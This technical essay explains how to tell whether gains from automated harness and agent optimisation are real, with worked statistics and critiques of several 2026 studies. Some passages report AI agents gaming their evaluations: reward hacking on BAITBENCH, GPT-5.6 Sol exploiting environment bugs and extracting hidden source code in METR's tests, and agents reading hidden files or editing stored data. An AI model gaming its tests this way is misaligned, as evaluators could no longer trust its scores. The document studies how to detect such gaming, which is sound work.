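For step 3, the developer can use tests written by someone who has not seen the candidate, a judge from another model family, or expert reviewers. Wahi defines the proxy gap as the evaluator's score minus an independent measure of quality on the same scale, and suggests subtracting the baseline's gap. Here the candidate's gap is 2 points and the seed's is zero. Wahi also warns that the independent measure has its own errors. New tasks can't replace this step because, as *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) points out, held-out tasks test whether a gain generalises, but not whether the evaluation that produced it was sound.

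### How uncertain each amount is

The next table assumes one attempt per task and the same variation between runs and between tasks as in the paired example, where the gain had a standard error of 3.0 points. It also assumes the independent evaluator disagrees with the original on 5% of each version's outputs.

| Part of the 12-point gain | Estimate | Standard error, 200 tasks per set | Standard error, 50 tasks per set |
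|---|---|---|---|
| Selection noise | 4 points | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Task adaptation | 4 points | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Evaluator exploitation | 2 points | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Improvement | 2 points | 3.0 | 5.9 |

Even with 200 tasks, none of the four amounts is two standard errors from zero. The total loss is much clearer, because the final gain is 2 points with a standard error of 3.0, which makes the original 12 points too high by more than three standard errors. The developer can be confident that the search exaggerated the gain, but can't tell exactly why, or whether any improvement remains. Detecting a true gain of 2 points would take about 3,500 tasks.

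With 200 tasks, four attempts per task would reduce the standard errors to 1.2 points for selection noise, 2.4 for task adaptation and 2.1 for the improvement. To detect overfitting to the evaluator, reading the disputed outputs is more useful than counting them. At 5% disagreement there are ten per version, so a person can check whether the candidate did the work in each.

Hu and Tang measured the error of such checks in their prompt experiments. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items not used in selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

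### Shortcuts and extra computation

New tasks expose adaptation only if they lack the pattern that the candidate relies on. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu et al., 2026) examined harnesses that three optimisation methods had evolved for LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. The option that said this was always the right answer, and all three methods learned to pick it.

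The held-out questions had the same pattern. One evolved harness for a model with 0.8 billion parameters answered all 53 held-out questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71. A holdout from the same benchmark would therefore have supported the harness.

On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the optimiser wrote a 503-line program for the same small model. The program looked up where each object is usually kept and never called the language model. It completed every task used in the search. Evolved harnesses also did very well on held-out ALFWorld tasks, including types that the search had not used, perhaps because the optimiser, Claude Opus 4.8, had prior knowledge of the benchmark. Such a program would be an excellent result if the simulator were the actual job, but it is no evidence that the model has become better at planning.

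Extra computation can also produce a gain that survives on new tasks and under a new evaluator. A harness that samples five answers and takes a majority vote costs about five times as much to run, and the developer could have given the baseline the same budget without any search. Ding and colleagues therefore measure two more versions: the baseline with the candidate's computing budget, and the candidate with its detected shortcuts removed. They divide the search gain into

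T = S(baseline with extra computation) − S(baseline),

O = S(candidate) − S(candidate without shortcuts),

G = S(candidate without shortcuts) − S(baseline with extra computation),

where S is the score on the search tasks. T is the part that extra computation explains, O the part due to detected shortcuts, and G the remainder. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and a person reviews its proposals.

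Across 21 settings with a significant search gain, O averaged 54% and T 14%. The average depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to the coding assistant's work, O was zero in four of the five settings and 23% in the fifth.

The method has no term for selection noise, so G includes any gain from luck. Ding and colleagues treat G only as an upper limit on real improvement. In two of the SWE-bench settings, G accounted for the whole search gain, yet the evolved harness scored below the baseline on held-out tasks. Comparing versions on the search tasks alone cannot replace the rerun or the test on new tasks.

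### Warning signs during a run

A common sign of overfitting is a search score that keeps rising while the score on unseen tasks levels off. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the gap between the two scores grew over the first rounds and was largest with the smallest selection sets.

A small set of unseen tasks can also hide a real improvement. With 50 tasks and a standard error of 5.9 points, a true gain of 4 points could easily look like a plateau. Scores also level off as they approach 100%, or when the tasks the baseline still fails are all very hard.

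Edits that name particular tasks are easier to check. A file name or unusual error message from one search task may be a hard-coded answer, but it may also be part of a comment explaining a general repair, or the name of a library that many projects use. The developer can remove only the suspicious lines and run both versions on new tasks. If the gain on those tasks stays the same, the lines did not cause it. An edit that names no tasks can still be a shortcut, like the rule for picking one kind of answer on LiveMath.

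### Why retention is unstable

Retention is the gain on unseen tasks divided by the gain on the tasks used in the search. For the coding assistant, it is 4/12, or 33%, using the original search score and 4/8, or 50%, using the rerun. The rerun is the better choice because otherwise luck in the winning runs looks like a failure to generalise.

Retention may fall during a run because later edits fit the search tasks more closely, or because the unseen tasks have less room for improvement. The fall may also be noise, since retention is the ratio of two uncertain numbers.

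Suppose a candidate truly gains as much on unseen tasks as on search tasks, and each measured gain has a standard error of 3.0 points. If the true gain is 20 points, the measured retention (unseen gain divided by search gain) will typically be within about 21 percentage points of 100%. If the true gain is 4 points, the measured search gain will be below 1 point about 16% of the time, and dividing by a number that small can give almost any result. A search gain of 1 point and an unseen gain of 4 give a retention of 400%, while the reverse gives 25%. A correct 95% confidence interval for the ratio is unbounded unless the measured search gain is at least about two standard errors from zero.

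In an experiment in *Bad Genius*, Meta-Harness selected the best of nine candidates on 30 questions. The selected candidate beat the original harness by 3.3 points on those questions, the equivalent of one question, but was 9.8 points worse on new ones. Retention would be about −290%, which has no useful interpretation, but the loss is informative because its 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 16.9 points. Luo and colleagues, who report retention of 110% on one benchmark and 65% on another, also decline to treat it as a test.

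Reporting both gains with their confidence intervals avoids the problem. To summarise several runs, a developer can divide the average unseen gain by the average search gain. Averaging the runs' individual ratios would let a single run with a tiny search gain dominate the result.

### Tasks gained and lost

The total score can rise even though the system now fails some tasks it used to solve. An edit written for one group of tasks may have broken something that other tasks needed, or the system may have been unlucky on the second attempt.

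*Beneath the Surface* (Wang et al., November 2026) compares sixteen evolved agents with their seeds. The agents came from one run of each combination of four optimisation methods, two harnesses (MiniSWE and Codex) and two benchmarks (τ³-Banking, a set of 97 customer-service tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2). Each evolved agent and each seed attempted every task eight times. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeeded, and coverage is the share of tasks solved at least once.

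Every agent solved some tasks that its seed had never solved, and failed all eight attempts at some that its seed had solved. Agents gained between 1 and 15 tasks and lost between 2 and 10. One agent's reliability on the banking tasks rose by 5.2 points while it gained 13 tasks and lost 10.

Some of this turnover would happen without any edits. An agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight. Two identical agents would therefore get different results on that task about half the time. In a benchmark with twenty such tasks, about five would appear to be gained and five lost. Running the seed for another eight attempts at each task would show how much turnover to expect.

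Transcripts give better evidence of a cause. On a database-recovery task, the seed failed all eight attempts and an evolved agent succeeded in seven. In the transcripts Wang and colleagues compared, the seed destroyed the original log while inspecting it, whereas the evolved agent copied it first. Another evolved agent fell from six successes to one on a rendering task, after submitting a program that depended on a file missing from the test environment. These were among the largest changes, so luck probably exaggerates them, but the explanations are plausible.

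The next table gives the changes in percentage points. The first three columns of numbers show how much the search, validation and test tasks each contributed to the total change in reliability on the agent's own benchmark. The last two show the changes on a second benchmark (τ²-bench for the banking agents and DeepSWE for the Terminal-Bench agents), with no further modifications to the agent.

| Benchmark and harness | Method | Search | Validation | Test | Second benchmark, reliability | Second benchmark, coverage |
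|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | AHE | +3.4 | +0.9 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −0.7 |
| | HyperAgents | +3.6 | +1.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| | A-Evolve | −1.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| | GEPA | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| Banking, Codex | AHE | +3.2 | +1.2 | +1.5 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| | HyperAgents | +4.1 | +1.9 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| | A-Evolve | −1.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
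| | GEPA | −0.9 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, MiniSWE | AHE | +2.9 | −0.4 | +1.8 | −2.3 | +1.8 |
| | HyperAgents | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.7 | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| | A-Evolve | +1.5 | −0.4 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +4.4 |
| | GEPA | +1.1 | +0.1 | +1.4 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, Codex | AHE | +2.9 | −1.4 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +8.0 |
| | HyperAgents | +3.7 | −1.7 | +0.7 | +3.1 | +6.2 |
| | A-Evolve | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.1 | +1.8 |
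| | GEPA | +0.8 | −1.1 | −1.5 | +1.4 | +3.5 |

Ten of the sixteen agents were more reliable on the test tasks. That is weak evidence by itself, because sixteen coin tosses produce ten or more heads about 23% of the time. One of the ten gains, the +0.1 for A-Evolve, is a single extra success in 216 attempts.

Each contribution is smaller than the change within its group of tasks because the group is only part of the benchmark. The test set has 27 of the 97 banking tasks and 20 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, so AHE's +1.8 on Terminal-Bench corresponds to a gain of 8 points on the test tasks. After this conversion, AHE gained about 5.8 points on the search tasks and 5.1 on the test tasks, averaged over its four runs. HyperAgents gained 5.5 on the search tasks and 1.9 on the test tasks. AHE therefore shows little sign of overfitting and HyperAgents shows more, but the difference could be noise.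 If results vary as much as the coding assistant's, a gain measured on 20 tasks with eight attempts each has a standard error of about 6 points. In Codex, AHE lost 6.6 points on the 19 validation tasks from Terminal-Bench and gained 2.7 on the 20 test tasks.

In MiniSWE, transfer to the second benchmark was selective. All four banking agents became more reliable on it, while all four Terminal-Bench agents became less reliable. Coverage fell for seven of the eight banking agents and rose for seven of the eight Terminal-Bench agents.

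The drops in coverage were a point or less, and the seeds had already solved more than 96% of τ²-bench, so there was little room to improve. On DeepSWE, AHE in Codex raised coverage by 8 points with almost no change in reliability, so its successes were spread over more tasks. The four agents in each group also share one seed. If that seed scored low by chance in its eight attempts, all four changes look better than they should, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

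### Exploiting the evaluator

If two judges agree about the seed's outputs but increasingly disagree about the candidates', the optimiser may have found something that only one of them rewards. Alternatively, the second judge may be stricter, or bad at assessing a new style of output. Exploitation is more likely if the original judge is nearly always more favourable than the second about the candidates' outputs but not the seed's. A person should then read a sample of the disputed outputs without knowing which version produced them.

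In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exploit a flaw when one is available. They asked seven agents to improve a prediction program by repeatedly scoring it on a public test set. In two of the three tasks, the training data contained close relatives of the public test cases, so a program could look up part of the answer. In the third, the labels were random, so no honest program could do better than 50% on new cases. A hidden test set did not contain the shortcuts.

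Two judge models read the logs, the final code and the scores on both sets. On average, they classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, meaning the agent had raised the score without doing the intended task. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often logged no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt that warned against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. These rates come from artificial tasks with deliberately included opportunities to cheat, so they do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

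Comparing public and hidden scores helps diagnose overfitting. On the random-label task, the median drop from the public to the hidden set was 25 points for runs classified as reward hacking and 0.5 points for the others. Of the other runs, 69% also scored lower on the hidden set, so a small drop is normal. The judges who classified the runs had seen the hidden scores, so the large gap does not independently confirm their verdicts. The hidden set was effective because its designers had removed the shortcuts, which a random split of the public data would have kept in both parts.

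Evaluators who detect an exploit must still decide how to score it. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In some tasks the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

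| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting an exploit as a failure treats the model as unable to solve the task without one, which may be false. Discarding the attempts that used exploits left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

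Counting exploits as solved tasks can change which version wins. Suppose a candidate solves 110 of 200 tasks legitimately and another 20 through exploits, while the baseline solves 118 legitimately and two through exploits. The candidate leads 65% to 60% if exploits count and trails 55% to 59% if they don't. The developer should decide whether exploits count before the comparison and report the number of exploits for each version.

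### Recreating a familiar test

When a benchmark has been public for years, researchers who want new tasks have to try to build the same test again. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human annotators wrote the new set, GSM1k, which has 1,205 problems, without help from language models.

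Zhang and colleagues put most of their effort into matching the difficulty of the new problems to that of the old ones, including the estimated number of steps per solution and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models released before GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

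Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorisation. Even the overfitted models could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of them.

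A gap of 2 or 3 points for a single model could be chance at this sample size. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a gap could also come from imperfect matching, from new problems being harder in some way nobody measured, or from models having learned the style of GSM8k rather than its answers. The matching checks make it unlikely that harder problems explain an 8-point drop, but they can't distinguish memorised answers from a learned style.

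Newer recreations give mixed results. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on fresh variants of problems from four benchmarks. Accuracy clearly fell on the two sets from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition whose problems have circulated widely, but the average changed by about a point or less on the others. Variants of existing problems are a narrower test than GSM1k, because a model that has learned the method for one problem can apply it to a version with different numbers.

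*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports stronger evidence of exposure. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. This correction is severe because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised.

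## The final test, and how to judge a published claim

Checks for overfitting help a developer decide what to do next in a search. The protected holdout then measures how much the system has improved, but this estimate is unbiased only if the developer has already made every decision that might depend on it.

### Running the test

Suppose the coding assistant's search has ended and 200 bug reports remain that neither the optimiser nor the developer has used. The final test has five steps:

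1. Pick one candidate by its validation score and freeze it. Save its code, the model version and the sampling settings.
2. Write down the comparison, the baselines and the analysis.
3. Score the candidate, the seed and the other baselines once on the holdout, over the same period and with the same evaluator.
4. Report the result, whatever it is.
5. Treat the holdout as used.

The plan in step 2 should specify the number of runs per task, the statistical test and how to handle crashes and exploits. It should also name one main comparison, usually with the seed. With three independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is about 14%. Without a plan, the developer could present a comparison that was significant by chance as the purpose of the test.

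Scoring a candidate once can include several runs per task. If a machine fails, the developer follows the retry rule in the plan. A developer who fixes a bug in the candidate and tests again has tested two candidates and should report both scores. Scoring earlier versions to draw a learning curve does no harm if the plan has already named the final candidate.

With four runs per task and the same variation as in the paired example, the standard error of the gain would be 2.1 points. If the measured gain is 3 points, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 7. The change probably helps, but the test does not rule out a small loss. The developer might still release the candidate if it costs no more to run. Trying the runner-up on the same tasks, or adding tasks until the interval excludes zero, would bias the result.

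The tasks can then join the search set, and the next version will need a new holdout.

### What to report

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Split | The number of tasks in each set, how the developer assigned them, and which tasks are related |
| Access | What the optimiser and the developers could see of each set |
| Candidates and looks | How many versions the search scored, how often anyone scored a version on the holdout, and any abandoned runs |
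| Evaluator | The versions of the tests, tasks and judge, the time limits, and any changes during the run |
| Budgets | The cost of the search, and the cost per task of the candidate and each baseline |
| Runs per task | The number of runs and the treatment of crashes |
| Paired interval | The gain over the baseline on the same tasks, with its confidence interval |
| Tasks gained and lost | The count in each direction, and how many tasks change when the seed runs again |

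This information lets a reader tell what kind of evidence each score provides. If the optimiser could read the tasks, the result is a search score. If the result was used to choose which version to keep, it is a validation score, even if the paper calls the data private or held out. A holdout score influenced neither the search nor the choice of candidate, as with HarnessBank's sealed test.

### Giving the baseline the same budget

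Extra attempts alone can raise a score, so the baseline needs the same budget as the search. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang and colleagues gave each of four methods five attempts per task. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The percentages are averages over the three models and two runs.

| Method | Use of the five attempts | Without tests | With tests, main score | With tests, solved at least once |
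|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | One attempt only | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | Each attempt builds on a summary of the previous one | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | One attempt under each of five versions of a shared harness | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | The agent rewrites the harness for that one task after each attempt | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

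With the benchmark's unit tests available, parallel sampling scored 82.0 and harness evolution 69.7, but most of this gap comes from how the two scores are calculated. The parallel sampling score counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passes the tests, while the main score for harness evolution reflects single attempts. Harness evolution scores 79.0 when any passing attempt counts. Nearly all of the remaining 3 points come from GPT-5.4 mini. On GPT-5.4, harness evolution was slightly ahead, at 89.3 to 87.1.

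The comparison therefore supports the view of Wang and colleagues that most of the apparent benefit comes from making several attempts. It does not show that sampling is 12 points better in ordinary use, because choosing the passing attempt requires tests, and a new bug report usually arrives without them. Sampling gained 14.4 points over the seed when the tests were used to choose the attempt, but only 4.1 when the model had to choose among its own attempts. That was still better than harness evolution, which scored slightly below the seed.

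Sampling and harness search also differ in how much compute they use after deployment. Sampling needs five attempts at every new task. A harness search of five rounds on 89 tasks takes 445 attempts, but only once, and each new task then needs one attempt. Since sampling needs four extra attempts per task, the search uses less compute overall after about 111 new tasks, if an attempt takes the same compute under both harnesses. This saving is useful only if the new harness is better than the seed.

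Counting attempts is also an imperfect way to match budgets, because a new harness may make each attempt longer. Matching total tokens, as in the Red Queen comparison of paper writers, or matching total cost would account for this. Wang and colleagues also left out the cost of editing the harness, which they describe as very small. Including it would only have made harness evolution look worse.

### Thirty-four held-out tasks

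On the 34 tasks that Wang and colleagues held out from a separate search, the evolved harness averaged 63.2%, the same as the seed harness. Each model made 68 attempts under each harness. The evolved harness produced about one more success with Claude Opus 4.6, the same number with GPT-5.4 and one fewer with GPT-5.4 mini.

If results vary as much as in the paired example, the gain for one model has a standard error of about 6 points. Averaging over three models reduces this to between 3 and 5 points, depending on how much the models' gains come from the same tasks. The result is therefore compatible with a real average gain of 6 points. Doubling the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 also produced no gain on the 34 tasks, but the sample was just as small.

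The experiment also tested only one method, AHE, without its component that looks for existing harnesses. In *Beneath the Surface*, a single run of AHE gained 8 points on 20 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks. Neither result settles whether AHE generalises.

### Adapting the harness to one game

Wang and colleagues found a much larger benefit on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score for each level is

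min(1.15, (human actions/agent actions)²),

so an agent that completes a level with twice as many actions as a person gets 0.25. Later levels count for more.

Claude Opus 4.8 played the 25 public games with a budget of 2,000 actions per game. It averaged 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, skills and tools during play. The adaptive version did better on 19 games, worse on four and the same on two. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

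GPT-5.6 Terra also improved, from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could write only notes. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared symbols in the image, and it cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

The score came from the same game that the agent was adapting to, and each game had a separate search. A tool that compares symbols in one game may be useless in another. To test whether a harness is reusable, someone would have to freeze it after some of the games and use it to play the rest. Wang and colleagues did not attempt this, because their aim was to improve performance on each game.

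The result is good evidence that rewriting the harness helps when an agent can practise repeatedly in one unfamiliar environment. The budgets were equal in game actions but not in computation, because using a tool did not count as an action and Claude ran its own tools about 132 times per game.

### The self-improving research agents

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent. The agent receives a program and a measurable goal, and edits the program until its budget runs out. An outer loop proposes changes to the agent's code, grades each new version on a set of research tasks and keeps it if it scores higher than the current version.

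In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 changes and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers at Weco AI, the company behind the work, had developed over two years.

The paper calls these grades private because the agent being graded cannot see the data behind them. But the outer loop uses the grades to choose the next incumbent, so 0.778 is a validation score. It is probably too high, since it is the best of many scores. The seven accepted steps averaged 0.011, and the paper describes differences of 0.004 to 0.007 between versions as within noise, so some steps may have been luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore do not use the grades as evidence that the gains extend beyond the selection tasks.

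For that, they tested the agents on four benchmarks that had no influence on the search. The table gives scores with their standard errors.

| Benchmark | Tasks × runs | Seed | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 10 × 10 | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | 22 × 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
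| FML-Bench, machine-learning research | 18 × 3 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 1 × 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

These holdout scores are the strongest evidence in the paper. On the first three benchmarks, the final agent beat the seed by more than three standard errors. The standard errors appear to measure variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, so they understate the uncertainty about new tasks.

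The final agent's results against the human-built agent are less impressive. It led by about one standard error on MLE-Bench and matched it on FML-Bench. It clearly won on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent was a weak baseline there, no better than the seed. On WeatherBench 2, all three runs of the final agent found a similar improvement, while the seed and the human-built agent each found a comparable one in at most one run. This is encouraging, but a single task is little evidence about scientific computing in general.

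The agents had equal budgets on each benchmark, with a fixed amount of money per run on three of them and 100 steps on FML-Bench. The final agent uses much shorter prompts than the seed, so the same money buys more steps, which is a real gain in efficiency.

The external tests cover agents from only one search, which had seven accepted changes. Two other full searches had two and four accepted changes. The tests therefore show that this search produced a better agent, but not how reliably the method would produce one again.

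Srikanth and colleagues also report less reward hacking on separate tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics processors. They tested each piece of code by itself and then inside a training program, for 38 combinations in total. They counted a combination as reward hacking if most of the speedup disappeared in training or the code crashed there. The count fell from 21 combinations (55%) for the seed to 12 (32%) for the final agent.

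This was a holdout result, but its strength depends on how many combinations improved and how many got worse. A net gain of nine would give an exact p-value of 0.004 if nine improved and none got worse, but 0.08 if 15 improved and six got worse. Some combinations share code, so they are not independent. The measure also does not establish an intention to cheat, because an honest attempt to write fast code can fail inside a larger program.

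The word "recursive" in the title needs separate evidence that an improved agent is better at making improvements. The main search couldn't provide it, because the human-built agent proposed every change. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues put the agent from step 47 in charge of three new searches and the human-built agent in charge of three others. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. These are validation scores from very few searches, and they correctly call the result inconclusive.

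### DarwinX and its four benchmarks

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, report an average gain of about 17 points from evolving the harness of an agent developed by Salesforce. The optimiser keeps an archive of harnesses and tries to combine those that solve different tasks. The average covers four results that provide different kinds of evidence:

| Benchmark | Tasks in the search | Tasks in the test | Baseline | Evolved harness | Kind of evidence |
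|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | The same 89 | 75.5% | 83.2% | Search score |
| TerminalWorld | 94 | 41 others | 61.0% | 68.3% | Holdout score from few tasks |
| WebArena-Infinity | 300 synthetic requests | 1,260 benchmark tasks | 43.5% | 93.0% | Holdout score with a different evaluator |
| SWE-bench Verified | None | 500 | 80.8%, from another harness | 84.2% | Transfer score without a comparison with the seed |

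WebArena-Infinity accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total gain. Without it, the average would be about 6 points.

On Terminal-Bench, 36 tasks improved and nine got worse, but the optimiser had used all of these tasks. For tasks that the agent never solved, the optimiser could also study another solver's successful attempt. The seven skills added to the new harness are general ways of checking work, not stored answers, so some of the gain may well carry over to new tasks, though the score does not show how much.

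The budgets may not match either. The results list GPT-5.5 at its default reasoning effort with the original harness and at high effort with the evolved one. Zhang and colleagues argue that effort does not explain the gain, because a different harness scored only 78.0% at an even higher setting. Running the original harness at high effort would test this more directly.

TerminalWorld had a proper split, but the evolved harness solved only three more tasks than the original (28 versus 25). The reported p-value of 0.45 is consistent with five tasks gained and two lost, which would give a 95% interval for the gain of about −5 to 20 percentage points. With GPT-5.5, the evolved harness also gained three tasks, but three of the original harness's failures in that comparison were infrastructure errors.

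Zhang and colleagues also present TerminalWorld as evidence for combining several harnesses. Four specialised harnesses solved between 24 and 27 of the held-out tasks and the combined one solved 28, but a lead of one task is weak support. A harness from before the TerminalWorld search also solved 28, so the test does not show that this search was necessary.

The result on WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of tasks in simulated web applications, is much stronger. A language-model judge scored the synthetic requests during the search, while programs checked the final tasks. One of the ten applications had no counterpart in the search, and the success rate on its 60 tasks rose from 25.0% to 98.3%. The average gain across the ten applications was about 50 points. Its standard error is about 7 points even when tasks are grouped by application, which is far too small to explain the gain.

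Zhang and colleagues also checked how the agents completed the tasks. They counted a success as a failure if the agent had read hidden files, edited the application's stored data directly or used another forbidden method. This removed 120 successes from the original harness and 17 from the evolved one. Without this correction, the original harness would have scored 53.0% and the evolved one 94.4%, so the gain does not depend on the correction.

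The size of the gain depends more on the baseline. The original harness was for coding, and its developers had only added a way to control a browser. Browser Use, a harness designed for web tasks, scored 86.1% with the same model. The evolved harness scored 49.5 points higher than the original but only about 7 points higher than Browser Use.

The harness evolved on Terminal-Bench worked well on SWE-bench Verified without feedback from that benchmark. But the 80.8% score belongs to another harness, which had a special skill for fixing code. Without the seed's score, the 3.4-point difference does not measure how much evolution helped.

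### A search without benchmark scores

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) avoids selection on benchmark tasks by never giving the search any task scores. An agent edits its own code after reading records of earlier edits, including the actions that failed. Two lines of agents develop in parallel for ten generations, and both final agents go to the test.

The headline gain of 11.2 points on Terminal-Bench is the largest of twelve results, which cover two final agents from each of two model families on three benchmarks. The average gain is about 4.5 points, and one agent did slightly worse than the seed. The paper gives all twelve results, but selecting the best one for the summary brings back some of the bias that the search avoided.

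Yang and colleagues also ran two searches that did use scores, from ten SWE-bench tasks. They removed those ten tasks from the final comparison so that no method was tested on tasks it had trained on. With the DeepSeek models, their own search cost $4.03 and the other two cost $7.90 and $8.59, with similar success rates. But the two score-based searches were weak competitors, because they chose among ten revisions by their scores on ten tasks, and chance strongly affects a choice based on so few tasks.

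### A benchmark with the split built in

*Evo-Bench*, from Huang and colleagues, builds the split into the benchmark. After a model has improved a simple harness on the 160 search tasks, the benchmark freezes the last version and scores it on the 448 holdout tasks. This prevents the model from choosing a version by its final-test score.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the best result, raising the score from 29.7 to 46.3. A combination of human-built harnesses scored 47.5. The 16.6-point gain was measured on the holdout and is much too large to be chance. About four-fifths of it came from web research tasks. The original harness had only a command line for these tasks, and the model added an obvious missing capability by building tools to search and read web pages.

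The smaller differences are less certain, because Huang and colleagues ran each experiment once. If scores vary as much as in the paired example, the difference between two overall scores has a standard error of about 2 points. That is larger than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and either the human-built harnesses or Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 45.8. Huang and colleagues also report that evolved harnesses surpassed human engineering on general agent tasks, with 59.4% against 56.3%, which is a difference of two tasks out of 64.

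Under the same limits on time and steps, GPT-5.6 Sol's search cost more than $500, while GLM-5.2's reached 43.5 for under $40. A developer with a fixed budget might prefer to run several GLM-5.2 searches and choose among them with a larger validation set.

Huang and colleagues chose the tasks for their benchmark by first running 12 harnesses on 2,329 candidates. They favoured tasks on which success correlated with a harness's overall performance, and excluded those with no positive correlation. This makes the benchmark sensitive to better harnesses, but gains on it will probably be larger than on the original task collections. With only 12 harnesses, the correlation for an unrelated task would vary by about 0.3 around zero, so some tasks probably qualified by chance.

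The 12 harnesses came from searches by four models, and three of those models later took the top three places on the leaderboard. They may be the strongest models, but the task selection may also have favoured the kinds of harness they build. Choosing the tasks with harnesses from models outside the comparison would remove this doubt.

The split also protects only a single run. Published results should therefore include the number of earlier attempts with the same optimiser, and the benchmark will need new held-out tasks once developers have tuned many optimisers on it.
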